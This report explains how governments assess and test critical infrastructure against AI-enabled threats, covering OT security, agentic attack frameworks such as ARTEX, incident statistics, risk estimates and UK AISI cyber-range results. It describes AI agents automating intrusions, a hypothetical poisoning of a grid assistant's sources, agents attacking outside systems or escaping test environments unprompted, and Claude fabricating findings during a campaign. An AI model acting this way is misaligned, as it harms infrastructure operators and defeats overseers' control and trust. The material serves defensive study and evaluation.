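# How governments test and assure critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats

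## Critical infrastructure, the agencies responsible for it and the threats AI brings

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security. Nearly every government includes electricity, water, health care, finance, transport and communications. Governments also add to the list over time. The US cyber strategy of March 2026, which Mondaq's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries* summarises, names data centres alongside the energy grid, water utilities and hospitals. The company or public body that runs one of these systems is its operator, and most operators are private. Governments are therefore responsible for services that depend on systems they often do not own, and much of their protective work is assessing from outside how well those systems would withstand disruption.

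### Office computers and plant computers

A town's water plant has two kinds of computer. Office machines, which handle email, billing and laboratory reports, are information technology (IT). Other machines run the plant. A sensor measures the chlorine in the water, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer attached to the equipment, compares the reading with a target and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. Staff watch the process and change the target from a screen in the control room. All of this is operational technology (OT), which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

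The two networks are usually connected. Managers want dosing records for their reports, so a link carries data from the control room to the office. The company that supplied the controllers may also want to log in remotely to maintain them. An attacker who steals an office password may be able to use the office link to reach the control room and change the chlorine target. In May 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian agency that coordinates infrastructure protection, urged operators to plan for cutting such links in a crisis. *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Collins, 2026) describes two aims: to keep supplying essential customers while the plant is disconnected from suppliers, telecoms and business systems, and to restore damaged systems while it is still disconnected.

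A disruption to a company's office IT systems can stop its physical operations even if no attacker reaches a controller. In May 2021 ransomware encrypted the IT systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. NIST reports no evidence that the ransomware directly affected the company's operational technology (OT), but the company shut down more than 5,500 miles of pipeline to contain any damage.

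### Why OT is hard to test and patch

A water plant cannot update and restart flawed software as easily as an office can update a laptop overnight, because it has to keep supplying water. According to NIST, even a reboot may be unacceptable in operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, test a change exhaustively before installing it, and then introduce it in stages.

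The equipment is also old. Office components last three to five years, while OT components commonly last 10 to 15, and a whole OT system can last more than 20. Many such systems run software that the vendor no longer fixes. Where a vendor still supports the system, it is often the only firm that can, and it may withdraw support if the operator adds another company's security product. Anti-malware software may not exist for a PLC. In that case, NIST suggests a compensating control, which is a protection placed around the machine instead of inside it, such as a firewall that inspects traffic on its way to the controller.

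Testing OT can also be physically dangerous. Many OT protocols have no authentication, so a controller may carry out any well-formed command, regardless of who sent it. A tester who sends the wrong command to a live plant could set a pump moving. IT security programmes typically put confidentiality first, while OT programmes put human safety first and availability second. A test that would be routine in an office can compromise both safety and availability in a plant.

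Infrastructure failures can kill people even without an attacker. In June 1999 a pipeline in Bellingham, Washington, leaked 237,000 gallons of gasoline, which caught fire and killed three people. The control system was performing so poorly that staff could not see the problem developing and react to it. A key recommendation of the accident investigators was to test changes to the control database on an offline system first. Security testers use the same idea in a cyber range, a simulated computer network, sometimes with simulated industrial equipment, where they can try attacks without harming anyone. However, a simulation leaves out many of the details specific to a given plant.

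### Four kinds of threat

In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, grouped AI risks to infrastructure into three categories: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* traces these categories to a CISA analysis of risk assessments that the agencies for individual sectors completed that January. DHS kept the categories in a voluntary framework later that year, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

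Attackers who use AI are the best documented of the three. DHS described this threat as the use of AI to enhance, plan or scale physical or digital attacks, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*. By August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and the FBI were warning of an active campaign against Siemens controllers in energy, water and agriculture. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, the attackers used internet scanning services to find exposed controllers and disguised their malware as monitoring tools, and AI-generated scripts sharply cut the skill and time they needed. The agencies told operators to take the controllers off the internet and to install updates as soon as they appear. Many plants can disconnect controllers much sooner than they can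 update them, because updates have to wait for a planned outage.

On 30 November, CISA warned of "agentic offensive frameworks", tools in which a large language model automates stages of an attack. It said it had responded to numerous incidents involving them but gave no figure. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes its judgement that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques used or the flaws targeted. If that is right, the familiar defences still work, and the operators most at risk are small ones that left known flaws unfixed and relied on attackers not looking for them.

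Not every attack on infrastructure involves AI. TechRadar describes a July 2026 attack on the OT of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement, and reports no role for AI in it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, concludes that AI can help attackers transfer techniques from IT to OT, but that an effective attack still depends on knowing the protocols, the physical process and the site.

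Attacks on AI systems matter more as operators install more AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC (the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre) wrote *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with agencies from five other countries. According to the guidance, operators typically use predictive models close to the equipment, for instance to spot a machine that is about to fail. They use large language models mostly in the office, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

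Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on the second sort. A grid operator uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices, and an attacker tampers with one of those sources. A staff member under pressure asks the assistant for help, gets a plausible but unsafe switching instruction, and follows it. The attacker has changed how the grid runs without entering the control network. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on how AI failures spread from one system to another comparatively sparse. Of the 226 sources in the review, only 23 bear on this, compared with 157 on the attack and defence capabilities that AI brings.

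AI can also fail without being attacked. Suppose the water plant uses a model to predict how much chlorine its incoming water will need, then starts drawing from a different river. The model's training data no longer match the water, so its predictions become less accurate. CISA and ASD's ACSC also list the risks of false alarms that distract staff, plausible but fabricated answers, and the gradual loss of manual skills needed when the AI is off. They conclude that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

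The fourth kind of threat is missing from the 2024 division. In 2026 agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction, reached real outside systems during tests although nobody had told them to. This could count as a design failure, DHS's third category, but that category naturally leads operators to examine the AI they have chosen to install. Here the operator may have no dealings with the AI's developer (the company that trained the model) and may not know that a test is under way. The checks it makes when buying software will not protect it, and the agent will look like any other intruder.

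A single event can involve several categories of threat. In the grid scenario, an attacker corrupts an AI system, perhaps with AI's help, but the damage still depends on a tired person trusting the system's answer. Thapa and colleagues argue that, because of this overlap, sorting threats by type does too little to explain how harm builds up across systems. The categories are still useful for working out who should be looking for each threat.

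### Who does what

No single body watches for all four. The United States divides its infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a federal "sector risk management agency" that knows the industry, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water. A 2024 presidential memorandum made these agencies the day-to-day federal contacts for their sectors, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Homeland Security Launches New Critical Infrastructure Security Guidance*. CISA coordinates across sectors and works alongside the sector agencies. For example, when Iran-affiliated attackers were disrupting PLCs in July 2026, CISA, the FBI and the EPA jointly updated their warning, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*.

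CISA is narrowing its task. According to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), the agency has lost roughly a third of its staff, and its October 2026 strategy gives priority to the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage. The strategy covers AI only briefly and calls it "super intelligence", a term now common in US official documents. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026) adds that CISA wants sector agencies, states and communities to be able to act locally.

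The Commerce Department is mainly responsible for testing the AI models themselves, through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center was reportedly renamed in October 2026, and Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) uses the new name, CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. As a result, operators cannot read what the government has learned about the models that attackers may be using.

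The formal link between the agency that knows the models and those that know the plants is a taskforce called TRAINS, which CAISI's predecessor set up in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories among the first participants. They were to develop evaluation methods and run joint risk assessments and attack exercises. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

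| Body | Main task here | Hold over companies |
|---|---|---|
| CISA (US) | Coordinates protection, issues warnings, attacks operators' systems at their request | Mostly advice; can direct federal civilian agencies |
| Sector agencies (US) | Know and support one industry each | Varies widely; some also regulate |
| NSA (US) | Tracks foreign attackers; designates AI models with significant cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409 | Indirect for operators |
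| CAISI (US) | Tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time | Agreements with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests frontier models | Agreements with developers |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Advises operators and helps them in serious incidents | Advice; regulators for each sector enforce |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | Can demand information and evaluate models |
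| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Supports member states with guidance and exercises | None directly; national authorities supervise operators |

### What a test can answer

Assurance is independently checked evidence that a system meets a stated security or safety claim. A vendor's own claims about its product do not qualify. One way to gather this evidence is red-teaming, which is authorised testing in which people or AI systems act as an adversary to find weaknesses. The value of the evidence depends on what the testers attacked, and officials and companies often use "AI testing" to mean different things.

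Testing a model shows what it could do for any user, including whether it could break into a network like the water plant's. CAISI has completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often supply the model with its safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators can measure its underlying ability. An alarming result gives every operator a reason to act quickly, but it does not show whether a particular operator's defences would hold.

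Testing an AI product checks whether a particular tool does its job safely, including under attack, where an operator plans to use it. CISA and ASD's ACSC give the hypothetical example of a system that predicts generator failures. It must give 30 days' warning, keep its data-gathering within 80% of the network's bandwidth, and rarely raise a false alarm. An evaluation of the model inside the product would not include these figures, and a tool that meets them at one site may miss them at another with older sensors.

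Tests of an operator check whether an intruder could get in, how far the intruder would go, and whether anyone would notice. CISA's red team attacked two infrastructure organisations at their request and published the lessons in August 2026. According to Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, the team broke into several workstations at the first organisation and moved on to further systems without security staff raising an alarm, while security staff at the second caught and isolated the initial intrusion. Model testing would not have predicted which organisation would detect the attack.

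A good result on one of these tests is therefore only weak evidence of how another would turn out. A developer's reassuring report on its model is little help in judging a dosing assistant that a vendor has built on it, and a plant that kept out CISA's red team may still have bought a bad assistant.

Governments can run any of these tests themselves, pay for them or require them. CISA runs its own red team. The Energy Department's laboratories come closer to the paid arrangement, since contractors manage most of them with public money. Requiring a test takes legal authority, and CISA's is limited. It can order federal civilian agencies to repair flaws by a deadline, but it can only advise a private water company to do so.

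Who tests the infrastructure affects what the government learns. Officials who run a test see the raw results, including the embarrassing ones, but they can test only as many plants as their staff can visit. Hiring contractors lets them cover more plants, provided someone in government can judge the work. A legal requirement to test can cover every operator in a sector at once, but the regulator may then receive a report from a tester whom the operator picked and paid.

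## How governments estimate the threat

To estimate a cyber threat, agencies judge how often attackers will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed, and how much harm a successful attack will do. They base these estimates on victims' incident reports, intelligence on attackers, AI developers' accounts of how people misuse their models, and tests of the models. No agency can test every plant and every AI product, so agencies use the estimates to rank risks and decide what to test first.

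### Where the evidence comes from

Incident reports are the most direct evidence. In the year to 31 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began when attackers exploited a public-facing application, sent a phishing message, misused a valid account or exploited a remote service. A team with one week to test a power company would therefore try those four methods first.

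Incident totals depend on what an agency counts. According to Computer Weekly, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said the agency managed 200 incidents between January and May 2026 that affected critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem". That ecosystem presumably includes suppliers, so 200 is not the number of attacks on operators. A new legal duty to report incidents would also raise the total, even if attackers did nothing differently.

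Some incidents turn out not to be attacks. In late 2026, a House subcommittee's staff director cited a nationwide halt to US air traffic when describing public worry about AI and cyber threats. The Transportation Secretary blamed a badly configured router for the halt, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. Even in a real attack, it is hard to establish what part AI played. A stolen password looks the same in the logs whether a person or an AI agent used it. CISA tells operators to watch for dense bursts of activity and for security tools that suddenly stop working, but a human attacker with ordinary scripts can cause both.

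Intelligence can sometimes show who was behind an attack and what tools they used. Horne traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states. In the United States, much of the recent intelligence concerns ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents for penetration testing, which is trying to break into a network with the owner's permission. Criminals and state groups now use ARTEX on networks without permission. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that analysts examined copies attackers were running and found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. Those models were cheap and showed no visible safeguards when a user described the job as penetration testing.

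Amazon collected its evidence with decoy machines, which recorded what ARTEX agents did between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign Amazon saw, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the agents stole credentials for AI services, and the attackers used the stolen accounts to pay for the AI that searched for more credentials.

AI developers can see the requests that attackers type into their models. Covering every stage of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft, used to be a sign of a skilled group, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that it no longer is. The techniques a user asks for still distinguish the most dangerous users, though Anthropic expects this signal to weaken too as AI-enabled techniques spread. A developer also sees only its own customers' requests. If most attackers who use ARTEX run it on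 DeepSeek, reports from Anthropic and OpenAI won't cover most of what they do.

Tests of AI models can warn governments of a capability before attackers have it, but how far in advance is now in doubt. The Australian Signals Directorate said in 2026 that researchers had used cheap, openly available models to reproduce many of the software flaws found by Claude Mythos, then one of the most capable models. The directorate concluded that it is no longer safe to assume attackers will trail the leading models by many months, as iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports.

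A high test score does not directly predict success in real attacks. In a 2024 study, researchers gave GPT-4 the public descriptions of known flaws, and it exploited 87% of them. A real attacker also has to find a machine with the flaw, then get from that machine to something valuable without being stopped. Trials in simulated networks are closer to a real attack.

### What the agencies conclude

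British evidence supports the judgement in CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 that agentic offensive frameworks, such as ARTEX, add speed and scale but no new techniques. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that the NCSC saw attackers use AI in real incidents, but never for a new kind of attack. In advice of 24 November, the NCSC said that the frameworks mostly exploit easy openings: default or leaked passwords, misconfigured cloud systems, and weaknesses in the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The frameworks often do not need a software vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

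This evidence comes only from detected attacks, and the current tools are easy to detect. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as heavy and noisy. Agencies would be less likely to learn of a quiet attack that used a new technique, so the finding of "no new techniques" may not hold for undetected attacks.

Attackers can also use AI agents to try old techniques on new victims. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warns that these frameworks increase the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes attackers try. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, explains why in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Skilled attackers used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Computing power is cheap, so agents can search even a minor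 organisation's forgotten web addresses, old interfaces and published code. The FBI likewise finds ARTEX especially good at exploiting neglected systems such as supplier portals and staff applications.

Fast attacks leave people little time to decide how to respond. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. To settle that decision beforehand, CISA says operators should name the people who may act and have them rehearse containment steps that managers have already approved.

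The agencies see the same problem but recommend somewhat different measures. Switzerland's cyber agency advises regular penetration tests. Ireland's agency recommends decoys, because AI agents that favour speed over stealth will probably trigger them. Both measures are cheap compared with replacing old equipment, though a decoy shows an operator only that an attacker has arrived.

ARTEX also shows how little time an agency may have to make its estimate. Its developer published it in July 2026 and said it was for authorised testing. Attackers were using it by August and went on to hit sectors including energy, health care, finance and telecommunications. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but by then others had copied and modified it, and a commercial version was on sale. The FBI issued its warning on 13 November, about three months after the first known attacks.

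*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, calls it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC also expects that attackers will likely use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK infrastructure by 2028. Horne made a broader forecast in a lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, saying that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across infrastructure.

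In UK intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%. Ministers can use that figure to decide whether to prepare, but an operator cannot use it to estimate how many attacks to expect at its own plant, because the forecast covers the whole country over about two years. The word "likely" is also easily dropped, as in the headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), which describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

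In an older assessment that looked ahead to 2027, the NCSC predicted that in the near term only highly capable states would harness AI's full potential in advanced operations, and that most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. The second prediction was right, and ARTEX is a good example. The first looks weaker now that, according to the FBI, people with minimal technical expertise can run complex intrusions against several targets at once. It is hard to score, though, because it depends on whether those intrusions count as "advanced".

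These estimates give less coverage to agents that attack outside systems during tests without being told to, but US intelligence officials have noticed them. In August 2026 Edacheril Mathew, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, cited episodes at three AI companies in which systems broke out of their test environments. He took them as a sign that agents may carry out large attacks in the future, according to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*. This is one official's interpretation of a few cases, and it doesn't show how often such escapes happen.

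### What AI did in real intrusions, and where it failed

The most cited case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude agents to identify targets' valuable systems, find and exploit flaws, and collect credentials. AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in fewer than seven times, according to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company GitLab.

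Anthropic's account includes failures that the opinion piece leaves out. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into only a few. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported having credentials that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

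The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work AI did, but people made the important choices. They picked the targets, approved the move from scanning to exploitation, and decided which data to take. TechRadar reported that the agents made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic had initially made that claim, then corrected it to thousands of requests, often several per second. An official who relied on the press figure would have overestimated the attackers' pace many times over.

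ARTEX's record is similarly mixed. In the activity the FBI mapped, AI agents catalogued more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users and machines, read stored administrator passwords, and looked for Windows computers that lacked a particular security product. When the agents tried to spread to the domain controllers, the servers that manage logins for a whole network, ordinary security software on the machines blocked them. This supports CISA's view that familiar defences still work. But because the agents looked for unprotected computers, partial coverage may not help much.

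In January 2026, attackers using AI targeted a Mexican water utility but did not reach its operational controls. They may have lacked knowledge of the particular plant, which Thapa and colleagues argue attackers still need. Alternatively, the AI may have known enough, but the plant network was well separated from the office network. A single failed attack is not enough to determine which of these mattered. The distinction is important because better models could supply missing knowledge within months, while a well-separated network would still hold attackers back.

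### From warnings to a ranking

To compare risks, analysts usually estimate an expected annual loss:

Expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

CISA's judgement about speed and scale is compatible with a much larger risk, as a hypothetical water company shows. If attackers make 20 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and a success costs the company $5 million, the expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $1 million a year. If AI tools double the attempts to 40 and the chance of success to 2%, the expected loss quadruples to 40 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $4 million a year, even though nobody has invented a new technique and no single attack does more damage than before.

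In practice, nobody has good figures for any of the three terms.

The number of attack tools found online is a poor guide to the number of attempted attacks. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November. The security company Infrawatch counted 10,848 services on 8,105 machines, but across several frameworks. Some of these installations may belong to legitimate testers, and an attacker can use a single installation against hundreds of organisations. People also disagree about what counts as an attempt. In August, US agencies warned about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers. *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn* (Jones, 2026) describes attacks on several industries, while *AI-Assisted Scripts Are Probing U.S. Industrial Control Systems* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes the same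 activity as probing. If every probe counts as an attempt, the number of attempts is much higher and the chance that each one succeeds is lower.

The chance that an attack succeeds is no easier to estimate. Published figures on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX, imply very different success rates. The security company CrowdStrike said the group went after more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4.5%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The Vanguard USA, also citing CrowdStrike, reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, which would be about 70% if measured against 200 organisations. The two figures may measure different things, since one organisation can contain many targets. For the invented water company with 20 attempts a year, the expected loss is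 $4.5 million at the lower rate and $70 million at the higher one.

The FBI's own text has a similar problem. Attackers compromised a supply chain serving customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup product. One version of the FBI's warning says this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments, but the version reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) six days after the warning's date refers instead to "attempted sign-ins". The security company Huntress identified at least 162 environments that the attackers had compromised. An analyst relying on the first wording would have overestimated the number of victims about fourteenfold.

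Loss is the hardest term to estimate for infrastructure. The ARTEX cases come with counts of stolen data, such as the personal information of about 67,000 people taken from South Korean financial institutions, but those counts don't measure the loss from a day without clean water. The formula also ignores whether losses happen at the same time, which matters to a government. If 20 companies each lose $5 million in different years, the expected loss is the same as if all 20 lose it on one day through a shared supplier. Repair crews and emergency stocks could probably cope with the separate losses. The ConnectWise case suggests that simultaneous losses deserve more weight than an average gives them.

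These uncertainties can reverse a ranking. Suppose the same invented company also faces one attempt a year on its chlorine controllers, where a success would cost $500 million. If the chance of success is 0.1%, the expected annual loss is $500,000, well below the $4 million from office intrusions, so the testers should go to the office. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $5 million, and they should go to the plant. The company can't tell from past incidents which figure is right, because at either rate it would probably have seen no successful attacks. It would learn more from having testers examine the route to the controllers than from another decade of incident reports.

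British spending so far follows the better-documented risk. The government has announced £70 million for a centre to identify vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the wider economy, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. This approach makes sense if most attackers use known weaknesses, but it helps less against a rare attack on physical equipment, which depends on how a particular plant works.

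### The sector assessments of 2024

US agencies had a chance to produce such a ranking in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI required them to assess AI risk in every infrastructure sector at least once a year, and they delivered the first assessments that January.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the assessments in December 2024. All of them identified ways their sectors might use AI. They also listed what might go wrong, but none measured the level of risk by combining how likely an event was with how much harm it would do, so the agencies could not fully match protective measures to the risks that most needed them.

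GAO attributed part of the problem to the template that the Department of Homeland Security had given the agencies, which did not ask for everything a risk assessment needs. A revised version still did not fully address likelihood, and the department agreed with GAO's recommendation to update the template. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that required the agencies to repeat the assessments each year.

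The government still does not publish estimates of how likely an attack is. CISA's November alert gave no count of incidents, and a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). There may be good reasons to keep such numbers from attackers, but an electricity company deciding whether to pay for a test this year or next has to guess the rate of attack, even if CISA has a fair idea of it.

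### How harm builds up

Even with better numbers, a list of attacks would treat each one as separate, while a serious failure usually needs several things to go wrong together. Thapa and colleagues therefore organise risk around five "risk dynamics", recurring ways that AI changes how a security failure starts, spreads or ends.

| Risk dynamic | Question for the assessor | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
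| Capability emergence | What new attack and defence abilities does AI bring? | Faster detection; evaluation against an active adversary |
| Infiltration pathways | Which data, models or suppliers could let an attacker in? | Records of where data and components come from |
| Cross-system propagation | How would a failure spread to other systems? | Maps of dependencies; limits on AI autonomy |
| Control authority | Who controls the outcome: people, AI or the attacker? | A restricted set of actions; a safe fallback |
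| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect, contain and recover? | Trained staff; incident plans specific to AI |

In one example, a grid operator's AI assistant gives an unsafe switching instruction after an attacker tampers with its sources. An assessor using a conventional list would classify this as data poisoning or supply-chain compromise, and the obvious test would be to feed the assistant corrupted documents. Using the five dynamics, the assessor would examine more of the chain of events. AI may have helped the attacker write a convincing false notice (capability emergence), which enters through a supplier's document feed (infiltration). A tired operator accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure (control authority). Other tools then reuse the same wrong information (propagation), and the operator and the vendor lose time working out who should handle the problem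 (response capacity).

Each step suggests a different test. Besides attacking the assistant, an assessor could check whether staff under time pressure reject a bad instruction, or whether the operator can find every tool that reads the same document feed. If staff reliably catch the error, the flaw in the assistant matters much less, but an operator that tests only the assistant won't find out whether they do.

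The dynamics also help agencies estimate the weakest parts of the formula. Capability emergence mainly affects the number of attempts and their chance of success. Propagation and response capacity mainly affect the loss, because they determine how many systems fail and for how long. An agency that considers all five dynamics is less likely to use the cost of an office breach to estimate the loss from a regional blackout.

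Thapa and colleagues built the framework by sorting published research under 50 questions, ten for each dynamic. It assigns no probabilities, so it does not produce a ranking by itself. Its evidence is thinnest on failures that spread between systems, which is also where a list of attacks is weakest. But operators can already measure one of the proposed criteria, the time between detecting a problem and containing it. If an operator needs four hours to isolate a compromised network, the fastest ARTEX intrusions would have reached privileged access before it finished.

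## Measuring attack capability in simulated networks and plants

Incident reports show what attackers have already done with AI. A government can test a new model in a cyber range to learn what it could help attackers do. The result helps estimate one term of the loss formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

### How a range test works

Engineers start by building the network. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The engineers leave weaknesses in some machines, arranged so that exploiting each one lets an attacker reach the next.

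The testers then give an AI agent access to the network, as if an earlier break-in had already succeeded, along with tools and a goal. In one example from UK AISI, the goal is to find a protected piece of data. They also set a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The agent works alone until it finishes or the budget runs out.

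Many attempts never reach the end, so testers also record how far each one got. They can divide the task into checkpoints in advance, one method explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. When there are hundreds or thousands of runs, automatic graders can also review the logs and summarise where agents get stuck. Testers repeat the exercise, usually ten times per model, because the same model makes different choices on each attempt.

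Finishing a long attack is much harder than performing any one part of it. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, with one try at each. It will finish about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). At 98% per step, it will finish about 52%. These figures are illustrative, since real agents can often retry a step. But they show why completions can jump from none to several in ten attempts when a new model is only slightly more reliable than the last.

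### Results on the two British ranges

UK AISI has reported most of its results on two ranges. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first exploring the corporate network to taking it over completely. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, so it more closely resembles an attack on a power station or water plant.

In early 2026, UK AISI published test results for seven models on both ranges. On Cooling Tower, even the newest models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

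Claude Mythos Preview did much better on the corporate network that April. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, but UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions against concluding that the model is bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on IT steps that come before the control system (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*), so neither failure was good evidence about the models' skill with industrial equipment.

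A month later, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that capability can jump notably without a new model release. A government that tests a model once, before release, may therefore hold results for a version that customers no longer use.

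Results for later models are harder to find. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, includes UK AISI's range tests. A personal blog post, Onyx Digital's *It was in the system card*, reports that an early version of Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and that any cyber skill it has probably comes from general improvement. If so, governments need to test general-purpose models for attack skills even when developers did not intend to build those skills.

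As of 25 November 2026, UK AISI's blog listed no posts from after July on range completions. Its September post on GPT-6 Astra was about how often the model carries out attacks that nobody asked for.

Published figures differ on how often GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a report on UK AISI's April tests, gives 2 of 10 attempts, while UK AISI gave 3 of 10 in May. The May result may come from a different version, because The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels the model in UK AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber". This is unconfirmed, since UK AISI calls it only "GPT-5.5" in its own text. Chance alone could also easily produce a difference of one success.

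Accounts also differ on how long a human would need to complete a range. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, or two and a half eight-hour working days, which is consistent with its description in the same post of such attacks as "days of work" for professionals. Because the 20-hour figure is an estimate, a different figure elsewhere does not necessarily mean that the range has changed.

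### Kimi K3 and the spread to open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI run their leading models on computers they control, so they can monitor users and block some of them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it privately, and no company can withdraw it afterwards. A completed range attack therefore matters more to an operator if the model is open-weight than if it is closed.

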